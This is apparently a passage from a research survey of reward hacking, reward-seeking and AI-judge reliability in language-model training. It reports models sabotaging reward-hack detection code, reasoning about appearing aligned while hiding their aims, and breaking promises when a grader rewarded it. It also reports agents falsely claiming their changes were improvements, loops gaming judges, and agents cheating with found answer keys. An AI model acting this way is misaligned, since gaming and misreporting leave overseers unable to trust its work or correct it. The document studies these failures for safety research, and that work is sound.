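A model trained this way has learned to pass the tests, but its score doesn't show whether it has learned to solve the problems, to recognise what tests usually check, or both. The same doubt arises when the grader is an AI judge. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) saw a model learn to manufacture alarming findings for such a judge.

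### When cheating on tests spreads

In November 2025, Anthropic published evidence that learning tricks for passing faulty tests can change a model's behaviour well beyond those tests. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues started with a model that had learned only to predict text. They told it about ways of cheating on coding tests, either in additional training documents or in its prompt. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training programme, choosing tasks they knew were open to cheating.

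At about the point in training when the model learned to cheat, it also began to do worse on tests of quite different misbehaviour, which nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims.

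Ordinary training on human feedback only partly fixed this. The model then behaved well in conversations that resembled the feedback training, but still misbehaved when it acted as an agent. A technique called inoculation prompting worked better. The researchers changed the training prompt to tell the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model went on cheating almost as much, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

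The new prompt left the reward unchanged and the amount of cheating roughly the same, but it changed what cheating meant in context. When the prompt permits cheating, a model that cheats is following instructions. Otherwise it is breaking rules, and training strengthens whatever in the model goes with rule-breaking. The text around a task can therefore greatly change what a model learns from the same reward.

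The researchers taught the model how to cheat and picked vulnerable tasks, so the experiment gives little idea of how often this happens in ordinary training. It is much better evidence of cause and effect, because the wider misbehaviour fell when they changed the prompt.

### Learning what the grader wants

A model that passes tests may have learned to do the task, or it may have learned to work out what its grader rewards and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second possibility reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match.

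The team used synthetic document finetuning, which further trains a model on invented documents that all take some false claim for granted. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but the model might have disbelieved it, or recognised a test and behaved as it thought the test required. In one transcript, a model chose the user's preference on the grounds that graders would reward that choice.

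Their procedure for matters of coding style went as follows.

1. They picked a choice with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks around text in a program.
2. They described a fictional world in which the grader prefers double quotes, and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers single quotes. They also described the reverse.
3. A language model expanded each description into thousands of memos, articles, papers and the like. The documents covered what each authority wants and never how AI models respond, so that the model under test could not simply imitate them.
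4. They trained one copy of the model on each world.
5. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used double quotes.

If the first copy uses double quotes much more often than the second, the model sides with its grader. The researchers express the difference as

gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers it) − logit(rate when the other authority prefers it)

where logit(r) = log(r / (1 − r)). The logarithms stop the measure from flattening out when a rate is already close to 0 or 100 per cent.

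The documents had to describe two authorities with opposing preferences. In an earlier attempt they described only one, and a model built to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a coding style that it had learned European law required, reasoning that the leadership would surely want to comply with the law. Similarly, a model that copies its grader's taste might be guessing at what users want, but this explanation is ruled out if the model also believes that users want the opposite.

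Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame that version's training more than the measurement, because the original model favoured the grader and training had moved it towards users. Their explanation is plausible, but the result also shows that the size of a gap is easier to interpret when compared with an earlier version of the model.

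They then applied the method to four stages of one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, which was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew from the early stages to the late ones, whichever authority the grader was set against. When the documents set users against the leadership, or either of them against European law, the tendency to side with one over the other changed comparatively little, so the model had become more responsive to its grader in particular. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and patchy on the other two, and the researchers don't know why.

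Quotation marks are a harmless subject, so the team repeated the experiment with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but its task then turned out to require that tool. In one world, the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while in the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted finished tasks.

| Stage of training | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in log-odds |
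|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

(The last column is calculated from the rounded percentages.) The late model was more honest than the early one when it believed that honesty was to its advantage, and far less honest when it believed otherwise. An evaluator who tested only the first condition would have concluded that training had made the model more honest. A second task, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports, produced the same pattern.

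The method also picked out models that other researchers had trained to reward hack. On one of the style choices, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed replication on Olmo 3, a much more open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. This was a student project on one family of models, so it hardly refutes the o3 result. Together with the small shift in Kimi, though, it suggests that reward-seeking depends a good deal on the model and on how its developer trained it.

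The o3 result raises the possibility that an AI judge might change its verdict to win other judges' approval, if it came to treat them as its graders. In Anagnou and Salge's terms, a reward-seeking model acts as if it had a stake in its grader's approval, and that stake carries over from training. Its standard on any particular question would then be whatever it expects the current grader to approve. Højmark and colleagues did not test whether other judges' approval has this effect, and their measurements apply only to the kinds of task they used. Their method also cannot show whether a model values approval in itself or seeks it for some further purpose.

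### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Training a model on more kinds of task can discourage tricks that exploit a single faulty test, because those tricks fail on other tests. It may not discourage a habit of working out what the grader will reward, since that habit is useful on nearly every task.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. The researchers checked the framework on different models and training pipelines. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study reward-seeking, and hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

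In an invented example, a training run has 12 rounds, and each round doubles the odds of whatever habits it rewards. A local trick earns rewards in only one environment, while a general habit earns them in every environment but starts out 1,000 times rarer than each trick.

| Number of environments | Doublings for each local trick | Doublings for the general habit | Gain of the general habit over each trick |
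|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | none |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 256-fold |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 1,024-fold |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 2,048-fold |

With six environments, the general habit narrowly overtakes the tricks, even though the total amount of training is the same. The toy model in *Physics of RL* produces a similar relationship, in which reward-seeking needs more variety to become dominant when it is less likely at the start.

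If variety in training environments favours reward-seeking, the industry is moving in a direction that encourages it. Lambert estimates that reinforcement learning for agents now uses about a million environments and, on balance, more computing than the original training on text. But doing the task properly also works across environments, so variety should help that too. Reward-seeking has an advantage over honest work where graders make mistakes, because only the reward-seeker benefits from them. Fixing faulty graders may therefore matter at least as much as limiting variety, though neither toy calculation shows how many faults are too many.

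### Written principles

Written principles seem to help because they can give a model the reasons that a score leaves out, but the model still has to learn them through training, and someone has to check what it learned. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, as an input to the process that generates training data, and warns against reading it as a description of the finished model.

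In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tried to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in a set of fictional dilemmas, which they used as a test. Training a model on similar cases improved its score on the test, but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training on material quite unlike the test worked better. When they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its misbehaviour on the test fell almost to zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped.

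The comparison with direct training is the most informative part. One model can do well on a test of conduct because it has learned about that kind of test, and another because it has learned something broader. Only a different test will tell them apart. Training on advice also carried over to the model's own conduct, which suggests that the standard a model applies to others and the one it acts on are sometimes linked.

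OpenAI has reported a similar success with rewards. It built realistic conversations in fields such as health, education and law to test traits like honesty and openness to correction under pressure, and rewarded a model for showing those traits. Across more than 50 independent tests of alignment and good behaviour, the model did better than a comparison model in over 80 per cent of them.

Jack Lindsey, who heads the Anthropic interpretability team that studies what happens inside models, is less optimistic. He wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is his overall judgement rather than an experimental result, but his team sees many more training attempts than are published. His view is also compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results, since their direct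 training failed in this way.

Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model that recognises an alignment test will do well on it, however it behaves elsewhere, so even a broad improvement across 50 tests could partly reflect a better sense of what testers want. They cite earlier work in which alignment training carried over less well when the model was more aware of its graders. One way to check would be to train a model on written principles, then convince one copy that its grader rewards breaking them and another that its grader rewards following them. If the model had internalised the principles, the two copies should behave much alike.

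## Training experiments in which models supply the judgments

Written principles affect training only when something applies them to particular answers, and since 2022 developers have increasingly used language models to do this. In the first such experiments, the model judged answers using a text written by people. Later experiments relied only on the model's own verdicts or on the answers it gave most often.

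### A judge with written principles

Anthropic's Constitutional AI has two stages. In the first, a model answers a request meant to draw out a harmful response, criticises its answer using one of a set of principles, and revises the answer. Anthropic then trains the model on these revisions. In the second stage, the model writes two answers to a request, and a judge model chooses the one that better fits a principle. These choices replace human comparisons in training a reward model, and reinforcement learning then proceeds much as it does with human raters.

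In the original work, the judge decided only which answers were less harmful, and people still compared answers for helpfulness. As with any rubric, the judge also had to interpret the principles in each case.

### A model that marks its own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues used one model both to write answers and to judge them. They first trained it on a small set of human-written answers and human rankings. The model then wrote several answers to each new prompt and scored each out of five, following written marking instructions. The researchers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer more probable and the worse one less probable without a separate reward model. The updated model then wrote and scored the next batch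 of answers.

A reward model usually stays fixed while the policy trains, but here the judge changes in every round. This could help, since a model that gets better at writing may get better at judging too. But if the model overrates a certain kind of answer, it will learn to write more of them, and nothing in the loop corrects the overrating. Yuan and colleagues reported that both writing and judging improved over three rounds. However, GPT-4 did much of the scoring of the answers, so the reported improvement in writing depends on GPT-4's own standard.

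### Agreement as a reward

When a problem has a short final answer, a model can supply a reward without judging anything. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, had a model answer each problem 64 times and treated the most common answer as correct. Answers that matched it earned a reward of 1, and all others earned 0. The model trained on the test questions but never saw the true answers.

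Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small Chinese open model, on its own majority votes raised its accuracy on the 30 problems of a hard American mathematics competition from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent. In one run, the trained model's average score ended more than 20 points above the starting model's majority-vote score, so the method did more than teach the model to give the answers its first votes would have chosen. Each round of training improved the model, which improved the next round of votes.

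The method worked even though the votes were often wrong. Early in training, the winning answer was correct on only 37 per cent of the competition problems, yet 92 per cent of the individual rewards were right. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to wrong answers differing from one another. The table illustrates this with an invented problem whose correct answer is 24.

| Ten sampled answers | Winning answer | Rewards that are right |
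|---|---|---|
| 18 three times, 24 once, six other numbers once each | 18 | 6 of 10 |
| 18 seven times, 24 three times | 18 | 0 of 10 |

In the first row, the six stray answers are wrong and correctly earn nothing. But the 92 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks, because if a model is right 13 per cent of the time, giving it no reward at all would be correct 87 per cent of the time. In both rows, training makes 18 more probable and 24 less probable. The gains must come mainly from problems where the correct answer wins the vote, or starts to win it as the model improves.

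Scattering also requires many possible answers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses the case of only two, in which the majority tends to be wrong whenever a single attempt is right less than half the time, and adding votes makes it wrong more often. If each attempt is right 40 per cent of the time, a majority of five is right about 32 per cent of the time and a majority of 25 about 15 per cent. This is a problem for AI judges that must choose between "accept" and "reject" or between "A" and "B". On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, the main models that Zuo and colleagues trained gained at most 4.9 points, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 1.4. They attribute weak results on hard questions to gaps in what the model already knows, but the small number of options may have contributed.

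### Learning to agree on wrong answers

A model rewarded for agreeing with its own majority vote can always earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every question. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) reports this happening when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on its own majority votes. A comparison version was trained on true answers, and at first the two improved at about the same rate. On a set of 17,398 competition problems, the self-trained version peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then deteriorated, while the comparison version kept improving. The agreement reward jumped just as the self-trained version's accuracy collapsed. By the end, that version produced nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

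The reward itself causes the collapse. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on majority votes pushes the probability of a model's most likely answer towards 1, whether that answer is right or wrong. Shafayat and colleagues could avoid the damage by stopping training early, but they needed a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop.

Training can do harm that an average score doesn't show, even before any such collapse. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked three small models' performance on individual problems during training. Overall, the models could already solve 44.5 per cent of the problems and kept solving them. Accuracy fell on 21.6 per cent, and only 0.7 per cent went from unsolved to solved. The harm was concentrated in the weakest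 model, Llama-3.2-3B, whose accuracy fell on 53.8 per cent of the problems in one test set, compared with 0.8 per cent for Qwen3-4B.

Among the problems that Llama ended up getting wrong, the correct answer at first won the vote about 58 per cent of the time. By the last third of training it almost never won, and it rarely started winning again once it had stopped. Llama's average score on this test still rose from 43.9 to 52.1 per cent, because it became more reliable on problems that it had previously solved only some of the time. Lin and colleagues call this sharpening and don't count it as learning. That seems a little harsh, since a user would notice the difference, but the vote did mostly strengthen what the model already tended to say.

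Lin and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no answer key. While the vote is still split among several answers, the winning answer changes often from one step to the next, and these changes taper off before accuracy visibly falls. By weakening or skipping updates on at-risk problems and giving some credit to common minority answers, they cut the share of problems on which Llama got worse from 60.2 to 28.0 per cent across their tests. *Co-rewarding* (2025) separates the source of the reward from the model in training, so that the two are less likely to fall into the same error. A model's confidence is not a dependable substitute for a vote, because a model can be systematically overconfident in wrong answers (*CoRE*, 2026).

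### Wrong answers that become more convincing

Voting doesn't work for most writing because no two essays match, so developers need an AI judge, which usually has no correct answer to compare the essay with. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested what happens when a model trains against such a judge, using a subject where the truth was easy to check.

Zhou mainly tested Qwen3-4B, using GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic word problems. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training problems, then judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou paired answers the judge accepted with answers it rejected and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. After two rounds, Zhou compared the judge's verdicts on 1,319 separate problems with the known answers. Zhou calls this comparison a hidden anchor because neither the judge nor the training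 process had access to it.

The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct stayed near 0.20. Zhou gave a fixed copy of the original judge the wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted more of the later ones, so the answers themselves had become more persuasive. The wrong answers it accepted after training were shorter on average than those it accepted before, and no more elaborate. They were neatly set out but contained arithmetic errors.

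As a control, Zhou ran the same training with pairs chosen using the answer key. The gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy no longer grew, and accuracy rose by 0.03. The inflation therefore came from the judge's verdicts, not from DPO alone.

### How large the gap can get

The gap between the judge's pass rate and the truth depends on three quantities:

- EM, short for exact match, is the share of answers that are correct.
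- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects.

The judge passes the correct answers that it doesn't reject, plus the wrong answers that it accepts:

pass rate = EM × (1 − FNR) + (1 − EM) × FPR

Subtracting EM from both sides gives

gap = (1 − EM) × FPR − EM × FNR

Before training, the exact-match score (EM) was 0.209, the false positive rate (FPR) was 0.651 and the false negative rate (FNR) was about 0.036. The gap was therefore 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or about 0.51. In one of the three training runs, FPR then rose to 0.906 while EM and FNR hardly changed, which widened the gap to about 0.72. The gap averaged 0.735 across all three runs.

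Since the false positive rate can't exceed 1 and the false negative rate can't fall below 0, the gap can't exceed 1 − EM. This bound holds for any judge, because a pass rate can't exceed 1, though Zhou presents it as falsifiable. The experiments show how close training brought the gap to the bound.

| Model and task | EM before training | Limit on the gap | Gap after training | FPR after training |
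|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 0.930 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning allowed, variant of the arithmetic test | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 0.540 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | not reported |

Accuracy was low in the first two rows because Zhou told the models to answer without working through the problem. When Qwen3-4B can reason, it gets most of these problems right, so the judge has few wrong answers to accept and the gap is small. The judge in the third row still accepted 54 per cent of wrong answers, but a developer who saw the small gap might wrongly conclude that the judge was good at catching mistakes.

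The experiments mostly used school arithmetic and models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The effect was also less regular when Zhou repeated the experiment with a model from another family, Google's Gemma-3-12B. The judge's pass rate rose sharply in three of five runs and not at all in the other two. Stronger models would leave little room for a gap on school arithmetic, but they also work on problems they often get wrong, where a judge is most useful.

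### Why three judges still accepted the wrong answers

Zhou next gave the trained model's answers to judges from three model families: Qwen, Meta's Llama and Gemma. An answer passed only if all three judges accepted it. On average over three training runs, 65 per cent of the wrong answers passed, and the lowest rate in any run was 55 per cent.

This is partly because each judge was lenient by itself. In the run where all three accepted 55 per cent of the wrong answers, Qwen accepted 90.6 per cent, Gemma 91.8 per cent and Llama 56.8 per cent. If their mistakes had been unrelated, all three would have accepted 0.906 × 0.918 × 0.568, or about 47 per cent. The other eight points came from overlap between their mistakes. The panel did hardly better than Llama alone because the other two judges caught almost nothing that Llama missed.

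According to Zhou, the judges' mistakes overlap because all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all wrong answers look plausible and half look clumsy, and that each of three judges accepts 90 per cent of the plausible ones and 10 per cent of the clumsy ones. Each judge then accepts half of the wrong answers overall. All three accept 36.5 per cent of them, nearly all plausible, compared with 12.5 per cent if their mistakes were unrelated. If training teaches the writer to make every wrong answer look plausible, 73 per cent get past all three. Requiring a majority instead of a unanimous vote would not help, since making answers more plausible raises every judge's acceptance rate.

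Using the whole panel as the reward made things worse, raising the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41 to 73 per cent. The model had learned to produce wrong answers that judges in general accept, since a larger Qwen judge that took no part in the training also went from accepting 56 per cent of them to 85 per cent.

### Answering before judging

The same Qwen3-4B that accepted these wrong answers could solve 93 per cent of the problems itself. Zhou first told the model to work out the answer before scoring and to reject the submitted answer if unsure, but it still accepted 71.9 per cent of the wrong answers on a sample of 128 problems. Zhou then required the model to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and counted the submitted answer as accepted only if they matched. The false acceptance rate fell to 1.2 per cent, although the submitted answer was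 visible to the model throughout.

About 90 answers in that sample were wrong, so 0.012 amounts to roughly one mistake. But a larger test, in which the judge solved all 1,319 problems without seeing the submitted answers, supports that figure. The judge accepted about 1 per cent of the wrong answers and 97 per cent of the correct ones.

The improvement has a simple explanation. A judge that answers independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so

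FPR ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy

For a judge that is right 93 per cent of the time, the limit is 0.07. The judge given the ordinary instruction to check its work was ten times over that limit, so the answer on the page was influencing its verdict. In the new procedure, software also made the final decision in place of the judge, by comparing two numbers.

When Zhou used the judge's independent answers as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This stopped the inflation, but the model's accuracy at arithmetic barely changed.

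Having a judge write its own solution before judging helps only if the judge can do the task. In a test on programming problems, Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 programs and ran hidden tests on their choices. Writing a solution first cut the gap between verdicts and test results from 0.378 to 0.227 for a judge with 8 billion parameters. For a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.588 to 0.637.

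The arithmetic experiment also favoured the procedure because the judge could reason before answering and the writer could not, so they made different mistakes despite being the same model. If both could reason equally freely, they would share more errors, which Zhou acknowledges would weaken the protection. The procedure also needs answers that software can match. A judge could write its own essay before reading someone else's, but no program could then decide whether the two agreed.

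### Self-preference

A judge may also favour answers from its own model family, but this self-preference is hard to measure because those answers may be better. For *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had human annotators compare 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve models then judged the same pairs, in both orders to control for any habit of choosing the first answer. A judge showed self-preference if it chose answers from its own family more often than the annotators and unrelated judges did.

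Nine of the twelve pairs of a judge and a related writer met this test. The effect was strongest for overall quality and naturalness, the most subjective criteria. Ten of the twelve judges also chose longer answers more often than people did. The judges included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are no longer the newest models.

Familiarity is one likely reason models favour their own writing. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) cites work by Panickssery and colleagues in which models that were better at recognising their own writing also favoured it more. When a model judges only its own answers, they all have the same author, but the preference could still favour whichever answer is most typical of the model. The preference matters more when systems from different companies compete for a judge's approval, or when AI reviewers read papers that AI systems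 wrote.

Asking a judge to explain its verdicts is a weak safeguard. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges often gave reasons that fitted their verdicts even when people disagreed with those verdicts, and that asking for reasons did not consistently bring judges closer to people. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on commercial systems, describes a better result. When a judge of code quality wrote its reasons before its score, its exact agreement with the reference scores rose from 42.6 to 51.9 per cent. That difference is only five repositories out of 54, so it hardly outweighs Mikhailov and colleagues' comparison of twelve judges. Zhou's successful method was also different, because it required the judge to produce an answer that could contradict the one it was judging.

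### What agreement between judges shows

Two judges that are each right only 60 per cent of the time can agree on about 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions if they mostly make the same mistakes. That is as often as two judges would agree if each were right 95 per cent of the time and their mistakes were unrelated. Agreement is therefore not evidence that judges are independent, and a second judgment adds little information if it is not independent of the first.

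Choosing judges from different companies doesn't guarantee that their mistakes will be independent, as Zhou's three model families show. Judges' mistakes also overlapped on programming problems before any training against the judges. Two Qwen judges and one Gemma judge all accepted the same 16.4 per cent of the faulty programs, 2.4 times the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. In *PRIMEAPE*, majority votes did not beat the best single judge. On a measure that gives equal weight to choosing A, choosing B and calling a tie, the best judge scored 49.4 out of 100, compared with 48.9 for a panel of the top five and 45.7 for a panel of all twelve.

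To measure whether judges make errors independently, researchers need answers they know to be wrong. They can then check whether the judges accept the same wrong answers more often than their separate error rates would predict. A source outside the group has to establish which answers are wrong, so the judges can't show that they are independent by comparing their own verdicts.

Removing known biases from each judge doesn't solve the problem. In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) measure how far a judge's scores move when something irrelevant changes, such as an answer's formatting. They then shrink the scores and add calibrated random noise, which guarantees that such changes will rarely make much difference. But they compare the judge with what it would have decided without the bias, and they say that this ideal judgment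 need not be correct. A judge that accepted the faulty leap-year function in every format would show no formatting bias, but it would still be wrong.

### Judges that judge judges

Developers can also use one model to check another's judgments. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) calls such a model a meta-judge, and describes a training method in which a single model alternates between writing answers, judging them and judging its own judgments. Yang and colleagues argue that a self-improving system needs automated evaluation to guide it, because fixed tests go out of date and human evaluation can't keep up.

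A meta-judge can catch a verdict that contradicts the reasons given for it. But the standard it applies also came from training. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of evaluation failures, that layers of model-based evaluation can add uncertainty when they aren't tied to a human or task-based check.

Small errors can add up along a chain of judge models even when every step looks sound. Suppose developers train one judge on people's yes-or-no verdicts, a second on the first judge's verdicts, and so on, and that each judge agrees with its predecessor 95 per cent of the time. If the errors are random, the second judge agrees with the people 90.5 per cent of the time, the fifth about 80 per cent and the tenth about 67 per cent. Errors in a consistent direction change the standard itself. If each judge accepts one in twenty of the answers its predecessor rejected, and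 otherwise copies it, the tenth will accept 40 per cent of the answers that people would have rejected. Developers could detect this drift by comparing the tenth judge with the original human verdicts, but not by comparing neighbouring judges.

Wahi describes a short chain of this kind. Senior engineers scored 15 code repositories on a five-point scale. Wahi's team adjusted a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, then had it score 39 more repositories. The team used all 54 sets of scores to test another judge. After tuning on 15 repositories, that judge matched the scores exactly 80 per cent of the time on those 15, but only 51.9 per cent on all 54. Wahi attributes the fall to overfitting, meaning that the judge's instructions had come to suit the repositories used for tuning. But a model had supplied most of the scores for the other repositories,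 so the change of scorer may explain part of the fall.

### Agent loops that mistake stagnation for progress

Agents that work for days without supervision also have to decide whether their latest change was an improvement. Park and Choi tested three ways of doing this with an agent that repeatedly edited a website to win more sign-ups. A simulator that the agent couldn't reach calculated how many sign-ups each version would get. The first method used the agent's own report to decide whether to keep a change. The second used a stronger model, which read the files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts. The third used the simulator's count. Each method had three runs of six cycles, starting from an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

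| Who decided | Share of accepted changes that brought no improvement | Average sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 56% | 76.7 |
| A stronger model | 44% | 86.7 |
| The simulator | 0%, by definition | 113.0 |

The agent described its change as an improvement in all 54 cycles, although 56 per cent of the changes brought no improvement. When the agent relied on its own judgement, the site reached an average of 95 sign-ups and then declined as the agent added customer testimonials and other standard marketing features. The stronger model rejected more of the harmful changes, but it still accepted 40 per cent of them and rejected 37.5 per cent of the good ones.

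In a second task, the site had to meet five written requirements, such as having exactly three sign-up steps. The stronger model made no mistakes here, because the files contained everything it needed. The agent's own reports were still unreliable, and half of the changes accepted on that basis achieved nothing. A better judge therefore helps when it can see the evidence of success, but it can't make up for evidence that exists only in users' behaviour.

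This was a pilot with one agent model, and the simulator made some failure likely. The judge could measure a page's length but could not know how many sign-ups the simulator would deduct for it. The simulator's standard was also narrow. When the agent removed the email verification step, the simulator recorded seven more sign-ups. The stronger model rejected the change because it would let in unverified users, and a real business might well have preferred that decision.

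Wahi saw similar failures in loops that rewrote the instructions of agents reviewing contracts and code. In one, the judge favoured certain stock phrases, and the loop rewrote the instructions so that the agent put them in every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the agent got no better at finding faults in contracts. Another loop, which was adjusting a judge's instructions, replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The scoring software could not read the judge's output after that and filled in a 3 for every mark. Since a 3 was closer to the average human score than the judge's real marks had been, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop kept the change. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that a rising internal reward in such systems can conceal several kinds of failure, including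 collusion between the model that produces answers and the one that checks them.

Wahi's remedy was to let fixed checks overrule the AI judge, and to plant test cases that no honest agent could pass. The idea for the planted cases came from an accident in which some agents found stored answer keys. They scored 100 per cent on a set of contracts, compared with 68.1 per cent without access to the files, and their cheating came to light when they passed a case whose official answer was nonsense. Wahi also held back some cases from the optimiser. On the largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-back cases, which suggests that the agent hadn't simply memorised answers. But an AI judge decided whether each of those cases passed, so the results could not rule out that the agent had learned the judge's preferences.

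## Training experiments in which models write the grading criteria

Even when a model does all the grading, a person has usually written the criteria. In 2026 several research groups had models write the criteria too. Their systems write a new rubric for each question, score answers with it, and learn from the results to write different rubrics.

### Why a fixed rubric stops working

A rubric-based reward turns a list of criteria into a number. Each criterion has a weight, and a judge model decides whether an answer meets it. A common version is

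reward = total weight of the criteria met / total of the positive weights

Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for correct facts and 3 for a clear explanation, and takes off 2 for padding. A correct, clear but padded answer earns (5 + 3 − 2) / 8, or 0.75.

*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this reward fails if the rubric never changes. Early in training, the model may miss nearly every criterion, so all its answers get similarly low scores. Later it meets nearly every criterion, so all its answers get similarly high scores. In either case the scores differ too little to teach the model much. Fixed criteria also leave room for reward hacking.

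There is much more evidence of answers tying at high scores than at low ones. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 32,653 groups of eight answers from a training run that kept updating its rubrics. All eight scores were identical in 24.5 per cent of the groups. The shared score was at least 0.8 in 95.5 per cent of those tied groups and 0.2 or less in only 2.2 per cent. But their model was already fairly capable when training began, and a weaker one might well keep tying at low scores. High scores also don't prove that the answers were good, as Zhou's arithmetic experiments showed.

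### Rewarding rubrics that separate new answers from old ones

*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trained one model, Qwen3-8B, to write both answers and rubrics, using a different prompt for each. A smaller model with fixed parameters, Qwen3-1.7B, was the judge. Training alternated between two phases of 50 steps each.

1. **Training the answers.** The model writes one rubric and eight answers for each question. The judge scores the answers from 0 to 1 using the rubric, and these scores serve as the reward.
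2. **Training the rubrics.** The model writes eight rubrics for a question. The judge uses each of them to score the same two answers, one labelled better and the other worse. Training reinforces the rubrics that separate the two most clearly.

A rubric's reward is

0.7 × (score of the better answer − score of the worse answer) + 0.3 × format

where format is 1 if software can read the rubric and 0 if it can't. If a readable rubric leads the judge to give the better answer 0.9 and the worse one 0.4, it earns 0.65. If both answers get 0.9, it earns only 0.3.

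No person decides which answer is better. Li and colleagues tried three ways of making the pairs:

- **Temporal contrast** pairs a current answer with one the model wrote 20 to 100 steps earlier, and labels the newer one better.
- **Inferred question** has the model guess which question an answer addresses and then answer its own guess. The original answer counts as better.
- **Rubric-conditioned** pairs compare an answer written with a rubric in view, which counts as better, with one written without it.

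Temporal contrast alone worked best, averaging 69.3 on 12 benchmarks, compared with 67.8 for all three methods together. But it assumes that the model is improving. If the model's answers only get longer, a criterion such as "covers the topic in detail" will still separate new answers from old ones, and the model will be rewarded for writing that criterion. The next round of training will then favour even longer answers, making length an even better sign that an answer is new.

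The rubrics became more concrete with training. For a question about the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the untrained model wrote five equally weighted criteria, such as "Correctly calculates the maximum area", which a judge can apply only by solving the problem. After 1,000 training steps, the model put 80 per cent of the weight on a single criterion that gave the answer, 144, so the judge only had to look for that number.

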